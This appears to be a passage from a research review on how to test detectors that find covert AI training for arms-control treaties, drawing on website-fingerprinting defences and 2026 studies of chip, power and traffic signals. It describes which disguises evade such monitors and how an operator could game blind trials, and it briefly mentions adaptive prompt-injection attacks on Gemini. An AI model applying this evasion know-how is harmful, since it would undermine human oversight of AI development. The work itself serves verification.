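Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why their attack succeeded and the earlier one by Cherubin and colleagues did badly. The earlier team trained at one end of the circuit for an attack at the other, sometimes had as few as ten examples of a site, and had to put all of a site's pages into a single class. An attacker who crawls chosen pages avoids all three problems. Nobody can measure how much each problem mattered, because the earlier data no longer exist.

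The studies also differ in which parts of the test were genuine:

| Study | Visits to detect | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Cherubin and colleagues, main test | Real users | Real users |
| Jansen | Real users, with times adjusted to the entry side | Real users |
| Shadbeh and colleagues | Automated visits to chosen pages | Real users |

The precision figures in these studies are hard to compare because the base rates differ. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate. It was 0.922 for automated visits in one study and at most 0.66 for the median site with real visits in another. Part of that gap comes from different thresholds and from classifying whole sites rather than single pages. Still, the work at the entry relay gives good evidence about false alarms among real users but much weaker evidence about how many real visits the attack would catch.

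Shadbeh and colleagues justify their automated visits by arguing that a program and a person load the same page in much the same way, because Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and gives all its users similar settings. That is plausible for a single static page, such as a guide for protesters, but less so for sites where people scroll, search and watch videos. For *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), Song, Mekala and colleagues paid 30 people to browse 20 such sites without Tor. More than 60% of the sessions included over ten minutes on one page. Classifiers trained on scripted visits mostly failed on recordings of these sessions.

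### What a treaty verifier could test on

A treaty verifier would have even less ground truth, because no verifier has a labelled sample of traffic from real covert training. An exit relay supplies true labels for strangers' visits. The nearest equivalent in a data center is the operator's record of its jobs, which a cheating operator would falsify. If inspectors caught a few violators, the traffic from those cases would be a biased sample, because it would overrepresent the runs that are easiest to detect.

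The verifier could start with background traffic from declared clusters, which would serve the same purpose as the strangers' traffic at the entry relay. Months of recordings from many sites would give a realistic false-positive rate for each kind of permitted work and show which jobs the detector always misclassifies, but they would not measure recall.

The verifier also couldn't be sure that the background traffic was innocent. Suppose a detector has a true false-positive rate of 0.05% and a recall of 90%, and 1 in 1,000 of the "innocent" windows contains covert training. The measured false-positive rate would be about 0.14%, nearly three times the true one. Using such windows to train the detector would be worse, because the detector would learn to classify covert training as innocent. Shadbeh and colleagues suspect that their classifier kept missing six monitored pages for a similar reason,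 since strangers may have visited those pages in the background traffic used to train it.

The results of a test also depend on which clusters are recorded. Jansen and colleagues did not recruit volunteers for their measurement, partly because the traffic would have been a biased sample with artificial base rates. Operators who volunteer for a treaty test may likewise run tidier or less sensitive work than those who refuse, so the agreement would have to require recordings from sites the verifier picks. Confidentiality could then become as big a problem as privacy is on Tor. Discarding the recordings immediately would protect the operators but prevent the parties from checking a disputed result later.

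The verifier needs known training runs to measure recall. Declared runs, which operators carry out at full scale for their own purposes, would supply some. The parties could also agree to stage runs that imitate covert ones and label them as they are recorded. Cherubin and colleagues labelled traffic this way on a small scale by having their crawler send the relays a special message naming the site it was about to visit. Staged runs would show whether the taps and the classifier work on real hardware with other jobs running nearby, and could later serve as control runs for a working monitor.

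If the monitor detected all of 30 independent staged runs, the verifier could be 95% confident that the monitor's recall for runs of that kind was at least 90%. That result might not hold for real covert runs. The classifier of Cherubin and colleagues scored 0.03 on real visits after training on staged ones. When Song and colleagues replaced their scripts with AI agents that browsed like particular kinds of people, accuracy on human traffic rose to the 80% range, which they could measure because they had recorded real people. Better imitations help only if someone can check them, and a verifier has no real covert run to compare its imitations with.

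The verifier can at least make the staged runs more varied. In the same study, accuracy fell by more than 30% when the classifier was tested on a person who was not in the training data. Engineers also have habits, so several independent teams should stage the runs, and the verifier should reserve all of at least one team's runs for testing.

In a blind trial, an independent organiser would hide staged runs in weeks of ordinary work, without telling the verifier's analysts when or where, and compare their reports with the schedule afterwards. The analysts would have to set their thresholds beforehand, whereas Shadbeh and colleagues reported each classifier at the threshold that gave its best combined score. The analysts would also have to find the runs in a continuous recording. The trial would also test the people and procedures that turn flags into a decision to inspect. The precision measured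 in the trial would not apply to normal operation, because the organiser decides how many runs to hide.

A trial on an operator's own cluster also can't be fully blind, because the operator's staff would have to make room for the staged runs and would probably recognise them. An operator that planned to cheat later could learn from the results which runs the monitor missed. It could also make its own staged runs unusually easy to detect, so that the monitor passed the trial and the verifier saw no reason to improve it.

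## Tests against a party that shapes its own traffic

In most of the tests described so far, the observed party did nothing to avoid recognition, but an operator that breaks a treaty would have good reason to try. Privacy researchers have long studied such evasion because they want to protect web users from fingerprinting. Most of their defences add dummy packets, delays or both. A fair evaluation of a defence includes the extra bandwidth and delay as well as the observer's remaining accuracy.

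### Nine defences tested again

In *A Critical Evaluation of Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023) re-tested nine defences whose designers had promised good protection with little overhead. They recorded 200 Tor visits to each of 95 sites, across ten pages per site. For most of the defences, they ran the designers' simulator on these recordings. They trained classifiers on part of the defended traffic and tested them on the rest, to represent an observer who knows the defence and its settings. Without a defence, the observer identified the right site for 95.1% of visits.

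| Defence | What it does | Observer's original result | Accuracy in the re-test | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD | Lengthens each burst by a random percentage | Under 15% accuracy | 94.2% | 54% |
| BANP | Adds noise computed to mislead neural networks | At most 16% accuracy | 89.6% | 20% |
| FRONT | Adds dummy packets, mostly early in the page load | 43% recall | 81.8% | 48% |
| BiMorphing | Makes bursts resemble those of another site | 19% accuracy | 81.0% | 61% |
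| Spring | Adds dummy packets by rules that a computer search produced | At most 46% recall | 80.0% | 93% |
| Interspace | Hand-tuned version of Spring | At most 35% recall | 76.1% | 98% |
| HyWF | Splits traffic over two internet connections | 36% accuracy | 56.8% | 0% |
| DynaFlow | Sends packets at a steady rate that it adjusts at intervals | 45% accuracy | 38.3% | 141% |
| TrafficSliver | Splits traffic over several Tor routes | Under 16% accuracy | 5.4% | 0% |

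The original results come from other datasets and sometimes use other measures, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences mostly have simple explanations. The original test of DFD used a classifier trained on bursts lengthened by one fixed percentage, then tested it on bursts lengthened by varying percentages. An observer who knows the range of percentages can train on all of it. BANP's noise misled a network trained on undefended traffic, but a new network trained on the noisy traffic was right nine times in ten. The original tests of BiMorphing did not include a neural network.

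Other defences weakened only after Mathews and colleagues built attacks specifically for them. Against DynaFlow, a classifier with hand-picked features was 18% accurate. DynaFlow's changes of rate still depend on the page, so the researchers gave Deep Fingerprinting the average gap between packets in each stretch of 25 cells, and accuracy rose to 38%. A defence may seem to hold only because nobody has yet put this much effort into attacking it.

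The two splitting defences, like Tor's own splitting feature, work only against an observer who sees just one of the routes. Of the other defences, only DynaFlow kept accuracy below 76%, and it more than doubled the traffic. In earlier tests, older defences that send packets at a fixed rate kept accuracy below 17%, but they more than tripled the traffic and more than doubled loading times.

Newer classifiers do even better. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) lists the strongest published attack on each of eight defences. The best accuracy is now 95.9% against FRONT, but only 25.3% against Tamaraw, a fixed-rate defence from 2014.

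Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the classifier used to test it. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, the attacks that used only packet directions had 32% to 70% accuracy on defended traffic. The others had 89% or more and also used timing, which the dummy packets disturbed much less.

A defence can also work on one site and fail on another, so testing it on a single site can mislead. In *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested defences meant to hide which of 100 pages a person was viewing on a known website. They tuned five classifiers separately for each defence and reported the best score, where 1 is perfect. At one setting, a defence called HTTPOS cut the score from at least 0.9 to about 0.70 on Amazon, but the score stayed above 0.97 on the BBC's site and Reddit.

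### A yes-or-no question

Most of these tests require the observer to pick one site out of about a hundred. Researchers originally made the task this hard so that a successful attack would be convincing, but Tao Wang argued in *The One-Page Setting* (2021) that it also makes weak defences look strong. In Wang's stricter test, the observer only has to say whether each visit was to one particular page. A treaty monitor has the same kind of task, since it must say whether a window of traffic contains covert training.

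Wang used 100 popular pages, each visited 100 times, and 10,000 other pages. Each popular page was the target in turn. The table gives the average results for k-fingerprinting, the attack that did best overall.

| Defence | Extra data | Recall, many pages | False-positive rate, many pages | Recall, one page | False-positive rate, one page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.3% | 3.4% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
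| WTF-PAD | 32% | 60.3% | 14.8% | 97.6% | 4.4% |
| FRONT | 67% | 18.5% | 7.5% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Decoy | 98% | 30.8% | 9.2% | 91.2% | 10.0% |
| Tamaraw | 107% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 91.0% | 21.4% |

Part of the jump in recall against Tamaraw comes from the higher false-positive rate. Recall still rose from 2.9% to 37% when that rate was held at 4.4% in both tests.

Tamaraw sends packets at a fixed rate and rounds up the total, so an observer can tell pages apart only by the length of the trace. In a simplified example, 100 pages produce ten possible lengths, with ten pages to each length. An observer who has to name the page will be right 10% of the time. An observer who only wants to detect page A can flag every trace of the same length as A's. This catches every visit to A but also flags visits to nine of the 99 other pages, a false-positive rate of about 9%.

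In Wang's data, lengths varied much less between visits to one page than between different pages, so the target's visits clustered at a few lengths while the other pages were spread over many.

Decoy failed for a different reason. It loads a random second page alongside every real one, but any particular page rarely serves as the decoy. The presence of a page is therefore good evidence that the user chose it, so an observer who recognises both pages can do better than a coin toss.

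Even a false-positive rate of about 20% can be low enough if the observer counts flags over many visits. Over K visits, with recall R and false-positive rate F, someone who never visits the target collects about K × F flags, with a standard deviation of √(K × F × (1 − F)). Someone who makes M of those visits to the target collects about M × (R − F) more. For K = 1,000, R = 90% and F = 20%, the expected count is about 200 flags, give or take 13, without any visits to the target, and 100 visits to the target add 70. Wang calculated that an observer could identify 97% of people who make those 100 visits while wrongly accusing 0.1% of people who make none. With 50 visits to the target, the figures are 67% and 1%.

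Like the earlier calculations for combining a treaty monitor's windows, these assume independent errors.

Covert training is also a broader target than one web page, because it includes many model designs and sizes. Wang tested an intermediate case, in which the observer had to say whether a visit was to any of 50 target pages. Recall fell only from 93% to 80% against FRONT, but it fell from 91% to 51% against Tamaraw, and the false-positive rate rose from 21% to 31%. Asking a yes-or-no question will therefore help a verifier only to the extent that covert runs resemble one another more than they resemble permitted work.

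Wang also strengthened Tamaraw by adding a more random amount of dummy traffic at the end of each page load. With 200% extra data, recall on the one-page test fell to 70% and the false-positive rate rose to 38%. The observed party could regain much of its protection, but it would have to send almost twice as much extra data as with the original Tamaraw.

### Limits on any possible classifier

Somebody may later build a better classifier than any that researchers have tried. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given kind of traffic, even with unlimited training data. It is above zero whenever different activities sometimes produce identical traces.

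For some defences, researchers can use the design to calculate the highest accuracy any observer could reach. Suppose that 100 different traces look identical after the defence has changed them, and that 25 of them come from the same site, more than from any other. The best possible guess is that site, and it will be right 25% of the time. Averaging this figure over all the defended traces gives the limit. Khajavi and Wang used this method to design a variant of Tamaraw with lower overhead, which in its most private setting limits accuracy to less than 30%.

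Such a limit applies only to the question it was calculated for. Tamaraw's proven limit applies when the observer must name the page. In the one-page test, Wang found that giving each trace the most common label for its length would produce a recall of 92.5% and a false-positive rate of 17.6%.

Most defences don't have such a convenient structure, so researchers have to estimate the Bayes error from recordings. Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2023), in *DeepSE-WF*, train a neural network on defended traces and use it to turn each trace into a list of numbers. They then find the most similar list among other labelled traces and check whether it comes from the same site. If e is the share of cases in which it doesn't, and C is the number of sites, a classic result from 1967 gives a lower limit on the Bayes error:

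Bayes error ≥ e / (1 + √(1 − C × e / (C − 1)))

For two classes and e = 18%, the square root is 0.8 and the limit is 0.18 / 1.8 = 10%. Any classifier using those numbers would then be wrong at least 10% of the time.

The inequality is guaranteed only for unlimited data. With 90 traces per site, an older method based on hand-picked features gave an estimate of 67% for the lowest error an attack could achieve against one setting of FRONT. Veicht and colleagues estimated 48% from the same amount of data, and about 10% from 4,500 traces per site. With a different neural network, the estimate fell to 4.2%, and an actual attack had an error of 6.4%. An evaluation with little data would have made FRONT look far safer than it was. For Tamaraw, the estimate stayed around 85% with more data.

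Veicht and colleagues also tested their method on a case where the minimum possible error was known. They merged the traces of several pages and picked one page as the correct label, so that even a perfect observer could only guess among them. The estimated error was higher than the true minimum, so the method still overstated the protection. The method also depends on existing network designs and works only in a closed world.

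Cebere and colleagues combine this method with an older one and use whichever finds more information in the traffic. They convert the result into the number of pages that the observer can't rule out. An observer who starts with 100 equally likely pages has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. If the traffic reveals 2.64 bits, 4 bits remain, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 plausible pages. They warn that the true number may be smaller, because both methods can miss information.

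For a treaty, a high Bayes error would be useful to know about early, because it would suggest that the verifier needs different measurements and that no better classifier could help. A low Bayes error would be much less reassuring, because these methods cover every possible classifier but only for the traffic they are given. The verifier also needs to know how well a detector would do against every disguise the operator could feasibly use, which can't be determined from recordings of existing disguises.

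### Who makes the last move

Mathews and colleagues trained their classifiers on the latest version of each defence because "it is the attacker that always acts last". That is reasonable for Tor, where a defence has to be public software that any observer can download and study. But a treaty operator could keep its disguise secret, and the verifier would have no labelled examples of it. The high accuracies in the re-tests would then overstate the verifier's accuracy. The original figure for BANP, at most 16% accuracy, was a misleading measure of Tor users' safety, but it may be closer to the verifier's accuracy against an unfamiliar disguise.

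The operator might even have a copy of the detector to test disguises against, since the parties would probably want to examine it before agreeing to its use. Keeping the detector secret would make this harder, but inspections would still reveal something about what triggers a flag. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's AI models from hidden instructions in the material they read, describes the same problem. Many published tests use attackers who don't adapt, so they overestimate security against attackers who know the defence and optimise against it.

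Research on detecting intruders is closer to treaty monitoring, because the observer is the defender. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) tests a detector for hackers who hide their origin by connecting through a series of computers. Dummy packets alone had little effect on the detector, but dummy packets and delays together greatly reduced its recall, measured at a very low false-positive rate.

The verifier has some powers that a web observer lacks. It can insist on taps on every link, limit the operator to approved equipment and cap the bandwidth. Tor users can freely send dummy traffic, but a treaty could require the operator to account for all its traffic. Large unexplained flows would then justify an inspection regardless of the classifier's result. The verifier can also keep recordings of packet sizes and times and reanalyse them later with better classifiers. A disguise would therefore have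 to work against future classifiers too, and few web defences have withstood later attacks.

Hiding may also slow the operator down, which gives the verifier more time. Suppose a 30-day covert run has a 10% chance of detection each day, independently of other days. Its probability of escaping detection is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A disguise that cuts the daily chance of detection to 2% raises this to about 55%. If the disguise also doubles the length of the run, the probability of escape is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The slowdown removes almost half of the operator's gain, but escape is still much more likely than without the disguise. The overheads measured for web pages don't show how large the slowdown would be for AI training, and a state with spare chips might not mind it.

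### Reporting the worst case

An operator that wants to cheat can choose any disguise it can afford, or none. If R(d) is the detector's recall against disguise d, with the threshold fixed, the verifier can count only on the lowest value:

worst-case recall = minimum of R(d) over all affordable disguises ≤ R(no disguise)

Recall measured against an operator that makes no effort to hide is therefore an upper limit on recall against one that does. Recall measured against a team of testers is also an upper limit, because a real operator may find a way to evade detection that the testers missed. How close this figure is to the true recall depends on the testers' skill, time and access to the detector.

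Cui and colleagues note that researchers test most web defences only against fixed attackers, which can make the defences look better than they are. Similarly, a treaty detector tested only against fixed disguises could look more accurate than it is. Testers should be able to adjust their disguises after seeing the detector's results, and the verifier should then retrain the detector and let them try again.

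*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a paper on internet-connected devices, distinguishes several levels of observer knowledge that a treaty test could copy. At the lowest level, the observer has trained a classifier only on undisguised traffic. At another, the observer has also trained it on traffic from the same defence. At a third, the observer applies that trained classifier to newly randomised traffic from the defence without further training. At a fourth, the observer starts with a classifier trained on undisguised traffic and updates it as defended traffic arrives. The gap between a treaty detector's performance at the lowest level and at the others would show how much the verifier depends on having seen a disguise before.

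Average accuracy across defences can be very misleading. In the re-tests by Mathews and colleagues, the observer averaged 67% accuracy over the nine defences, but a party free to choose among them would have picked TrafficSliver, which cut accuracy to 5%. If the observer could see every route, the two defences that split traffic across routes would no longer help. The lowest accuracy among the remaining seven would be 38%, against DynaFlow, which requires sending 141% more data. Complete coverage would raise the observer's worst-case accuracy far more than any change to the classifier in those tests.

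A test report should give the lowest recall the testers achieved at a stated false-positive rate, how much the disguise slowed the run, how much extra equipment it needed, and how much the testers knew about the detector. It can do so without publishing the disguise itself. The recall and the false-positive rate have to come from the same version of the detector, because lowering the threshold to catch disguised runs also flags more permitted work.

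## Classifiers trained to recognise AI training

Several teams have tried to recognise AI training from outside the software, most of them in 2026. Few used network traffic, which website fingerprinting relies on. The others used the chip's own readings, the current it draws, or the simulated power use of a whole facility. A good result with one signal doesn't carry over to another, because each has its own sources of error.

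### Traffic between two servers

The bandwidth-limit prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin is the closest thing to a treaty monitor that sees only traffic volume. They measured a 100,000-fold gap between training and text serving, but tested only a few programs. To represent forbidden work, they further trained two existing language models. To represent permitted work, they ran one text model, one image generator and one video generator. The tests used four NVIDIA A100 chips in two servers connected by ordinary Ethernet.

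They set one alarm threshold at 1 megabyte per second and another at 2 gigabytes per hour, mostly by looking at graphs of these same runs. That left no data for testing the thresholds, and they give no error rates. Fixing the thresholds in advance would not have helped much with so few programs. If 63% of all kinds of permitted work triggered an alarm, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that three kinds chosen at random would trigger none (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

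The permitted work was also light. If traffic grows in proportion to requests, doubling the image generator's rate to one request per second would push its traffic peaks, which were 700 kilobytes per second, past the limit. A service that sent 700 kilobytes per second for an hour would total about 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alarm. The text model ran on a single server, so the two servers exchanged little data while it answered, but a production service may spread one model over many servers.

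Some permitted services exchange far more data. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes the systems behind recommendations, search and advertising at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. The machines that answer users fetch model parameters from other servers over the network. Training machines also fetch parameters, but they send updates back as well. By January 2022, these systems covered hundreds of clusters and tens of thousands of machines. A limit on volume alone might flag the machines that answer users, although the direction of the traffic could help distinguish them from training machines.

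Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested one low-communication training method, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the limit. This is encouraging, because low-communication training is the main threat to any rule based on bandwidth, but the result covers only one method on a very small cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't know whether a dangerous run could use much less traffic, and they did not test reinforcement learning. They also call their version of the monitoring "trivially spoofable", because the software runs on the operator's machines.

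Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so it recorded volume but not the pattern of individual bursts that a fingerprinting classifier would use. On a working cluster, several jobs may also share the network. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports measurements from a cluster where engineers develop language models. Its network switches counted bytes, but each count combined the traffic of every job in that part of the cluster. Around one job's peak, traffic between switches varied from about 616 to 1,232 gigabytes per second within a few seconds, and a second job on six machines accounted for some of it. A verifier with only such totals could not tell which job had sent which traffic.

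### Links inside one machine

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) studied an attack in which a spy program shares a machine with a victim and observes traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The spy measured how much the victim's traffic delayed its own transfers and, where the chip's driver allowed it, read counters of the data that crossed each link. The researchers trained a classifier to identify from these measurements which of 18 programs the victim was running. Ten of the programs trained neural networks and eight simulated molecules.

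The team recorded each program 50 times and used 80% of the recordings to train the classifiers. With two chips, the best classifier correctly identified the program in 176 of the 180 test recordings. With eight chips, the best scores on the two machines tested were about 91% and 85%. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

No program served a model to users, so the test can't show whether traffic on these links distinguishes training from serving. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would, because operators split models across the chips in a server for both. Every program in the test set was also in the training set. The networks were small by current standards, all ten were trained on the same collection of handwritten digits, and the chips belonged to two old generations. The task was harder than a verifier's in one respect, because confusing two versions of the same network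 counted as an error even though both were training.

### A production cluster without innocent work

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, worked with traffic from a production platform and built a tool that helps a cloud provider find slow training jobs without access to its customers' code. The network switches record the start time, size, duration and addresses at both ends of each data transfer. The tool uses these records, without needing the content of the transfers, to group together all chips that exchange data. It then uses the size and timing of the transfers to work out how each job divides its model among its chips.

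From one minute of records, the tool found 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips, which the team confirmed with the customers' help. On five jobs with 1,024 chips each, it correctly classified the type of communication between every pair of chips, or 96% of pairs without a final correction step. On another job of the same size, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error below 0.3%.

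These results suggest that simple transfer records reveal a lot about large training runs when nobody tries to hide them. But the tool treats any group of chips exchanging data as a training job, so it would also label a weather simulation or a large chatbot as training. Jiang and colleagues could not have observed this kind of false positive, because every job in their test was training. The jobs also came from internal customers who cooperated with the team.

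As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a classifier can use encrypted traffic from a production cluster to distinguish AI training from other work. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses encrypted AI traffic, but that traffic is between users and language models on a laboratory server with two chips. Its classifiers identify the model, the kind of prompt or the task that a group of AI agents is working on. The best evidence about error rates in recognising training comes from signals other than traffic.

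### Readings that the chip reports

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the rate of data exchange with the host computer. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these, 867 (62%) were training runs, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 served models, and the remaining 185 covered scientific programs, cryptocurrency mining, video and graphics work, idle chips and a few other programs.

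Their classifier, a random forest of 400 decision trees, labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. A detector that flagged every run would have been correct for 62% of them. Rahman and Tajdari put all windows from a run in either the training set or the test set, but the classifier could still have been trained on other runs of the same program, because the 1,404 runs came from only about 160 programs. To check whether this mattered, they trained a classifier only on undisguised programs, leaving out one at a time. Its accuracy on the omitted program averaged 97.6%, so the classifier did not depend much on having been trained on the same program.

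They also tested the classifier on chip models left out of its training data, a test that few website-fingerprinting studies have an equivalent for. Each of the nine chip models was left out in turn, and the classifier made no errors on eight of them. The exception was the B200, where accuracy was 99.8% according to the results table and 99.4% according to the text. Variety in the training data mattered a great deal, since classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-center chips. However, the left-out chip ran many of the same programs as the others, so a new kind of work on a new chip could be harder to classify.

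When the training data included all nine chip models, the classifier also made no errors on new runs of undisguised work. But in the test that produced the 98.2%, it flagged 3.06% of innocent windows. Learning to catch disguised training may have made the classifier more likely to flag innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari don't break the false positives down by type of work, so a verifier could not tell from their results which permitted jobs would be wrongly flagged.

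They also compared the classifier with simpler methods. A linear classifier scored 89.8% on the same data. They then calculated the number of operations per byte of memory traffic for 286 ways of running models on one chip without training them. For 101 of these (35%), the result fell within the range for training. A rule based on that number alone would raise many false alarms, so the changes over time that the random forest uses seem necessary.

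Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge important gaps in their sample of innocent work. It leaves out data processing, predictive analytics and services with many simultaneous users, all of which are common in data centers. No run used more than eight chips or more than one machine. The whole collection took about 65 hours, so an average run lasted less than three minutes, which is too short to show whether a job wrongly flagged once would stay flagged all day.

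The researchers tested disguises in five rounds. In each round, they designed new disguises, measured how often the existing classifier caught them, and then retrained the classifier. For the last round, they designed the disguises with full knowledge of the classifier. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates in each round.

| Round | Classifier from before the round | Retrained on other disguises only | Retrained on the same disguise |
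|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The disguises fall into 20 families. Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time and trained on the rest, which is a much better test than a random split. Average detection was 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2% over all 20. The lowest rate for any family was 42.6%.

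Even this test gave the classifier some help, because it had trained on related disguises from the same round. A verifier facing a really new kind of disguise may get results closer to those in the first column. In four of the five rounds, at least one disguise got past the earlier classifier more than half the time.

The multi-chip results are the most relevant to a treaty, since a large training run can't fit on one chip. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of training in each of the four multi-chip families when it had not seen that family before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive communication between chips, although none of their nine readings directly measures NVLink traffic. All four families date from the fourth round, before the disguises were designed using knowledge of the classifier.

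A verifier also needs a false-positive rate, which the tests on disguised runs can't provide. Every disguised run is training, so the tests measure only recall. If the false-positive rate stayed at 3.06% while recall fell to 42.6%, a flag would multiply the odds of a violation by about 14, compared with 32 at the published recall. An unflagged window would offer little reassurance, because it would divide the odds by only 1.7, compared with 88.

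All these figures are valid only if the readings are genuine. Software under the operator's control normally collects them, so Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a working monitor would need extra hardware to protect the readings from tampering.

### Current in the power cables

An inspector's own sensor would not depend on the chip's reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, of which 510 (55%) were of training, 170 of serving and 250 of non-AI programs. The training and serving recordings used 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier put 97% of the 930 recordings in the correct class.

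The researchers recorded every setup ten times but kept all recordings of the same model on one side of the split. They also matched the amount of text that each model processed at once in training and in serving, so the classifier could not use that difference to tell the two apart.

The serving recordings were also less realistic because the models processed prompts repeatedly but never generated an answer, whereas a real chatbot generates its answers one token at a time. The non-AI recordings were mostly of short routines, such as sorting numbers, multiplying matrices or copying memory, and also included an idle chip. A complete application, such as a weather simulation, would mix many such routines.

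Gargiulo and Kulp also set up the training so that every recording contained at least one complete update of the model's parameters, the part of training that stands out most in the current. A five-second recording of a larger run could miss the update altogether, since one step takes 6.2 seconds in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example.

An accuracy of 97% leaves the false-positive rate uncertain. The classifier got about 32 recordings wrong. If it mistook innocent work for training in all 32, it would have flagged 7.6% of the 420 innocent recordings. If it never made that mistake, the false-positive rate would be zero.

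The team then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on undisguised work and the other three disguises, then tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the four. For the hardest disguise, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was 48% to 88%. When the classifier had been trained on that disguise but not on the model being tested, the interval was 86% to 100%, so a new disguise hindered detection more than a new model did.

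Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the brief trace of a parameter update. They designed this rule after finding that the classifier missed the disguise, so the 98% does not measure how well the system would detect a new disguise. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it did add some when they tested it on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

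All of these results come from a single chip. Kimpson later measured the current of the same chip model, with hardware from the same supplier, so that work also doesn't show whether the method carries over to other chip models. Rahman and Tajdari got poor results when they trained on only one consumer chip, which is a reason to check whether it does.

### Power use of a simulated facility

A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it would record the combined power of thousands of chips and everything else in the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During training, the simulated chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, and power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. Their detector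 searches for this rhythm and follows it when it speeds up or slows down.

Each test compared 200 five-minute traces of a facility with a large training run and 200 traces with serving in place of that run. Both sets also included several small training and fine-tuning jobs, which make the traces without a large run harder to classify than traces of serving alone. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised large training runs with a false-positive rate of 1%.

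Two older methods, which look for a fixed rhythm, did much worse. The better of the two detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. Real runs drift because a hot chip or a congested link can slow every step for hours.

The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on the same 200 innocent traces they used to choose the threshold, which they set so that it wrongly flagged two of them as training. With so few traces, the true rate could be above 3%.

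They tried eight kinds of disguise, and the strongest hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. They then combined the evidence from a whole day, with a threshold that produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. This caught 87% of the runs with the strongest disguise. But for 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching longer would not have helped. In a small experiment with a real language model, training the model equally well under the same disguise took 93% more computation. Nobody has measured how much extra computation a large model would need.

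Kimpson and colleagues also tested classifiers on innocent work that the classifiers' designers had left out. They built three classifiers, one of them modelled on Rahman and Tajdari's, that separated simulated training from simulated serving perfectly, even when the team changed the length of the traces, the range of rhythms or the noise in the meter. But when the team tested them on five new loads that were not training, all three classifiers labelled each load as training in at least 97% of traces.

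Two of the loads performed most or all of training's calculations without updating a model, so mistaking them for training was almost inevitable. The others were a non-AI program with a regular cycle, a model serving requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. The team designed these loads to resemble training, so the 97% is not an estimate of how often a real facility would trigger a false alarm. It does show that a classifier can score perfectly in a closed-world test and still fail almost completely on other work. Such regular loads also exist outside the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm from the power controller of a real A100 chip that repeated every two to three seconds.

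### The tests side by side

The table compares the six tests on the issues that caused problems in website fingerprinting. The last column gives the lowest detection rate for a disguise the classifier was not trained on.

| Test | Signal | Share of training | How the data were split | Innocent work | What was held out | Lowest detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between servers | 3 of 6 workloads | No split | Text, image and video serving | Nothing | The one method tested was detected |
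| Zhang and colleagues | Delays and counters on chip links | 10 of 18 programs | By recording | Molecular simulations, no serving | Nothing | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Records of data transfers | 100% | No split, fixed rules | None | Nothing | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip | 62% of runs | By run | Serving, scientific programs, mining, graphics, idle chips | Programs, chip models and families of disguise, in separate tests | 43% |
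| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one chip | 55% of undisguised recordings | By AI model | Reading prompts, short non-AI routines, idle chip | AI models and disguises, in separate tests | 48–88%, before the extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | 50% | New simulated traces, but threshold set on the test traces | Serving, with small training jobs in the background | Five non-training loads, nearly always flagged | 27% per five minutes, 87% per day |

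The tests with chip readings and supply current avoid the worst kind of leakage, because their designers kept related recordings together. Base rates are still a problem in all six tests, because AI training made up at least half of each one. If one window in 1,000 contained a violation, Rahman and Tajdari's published error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

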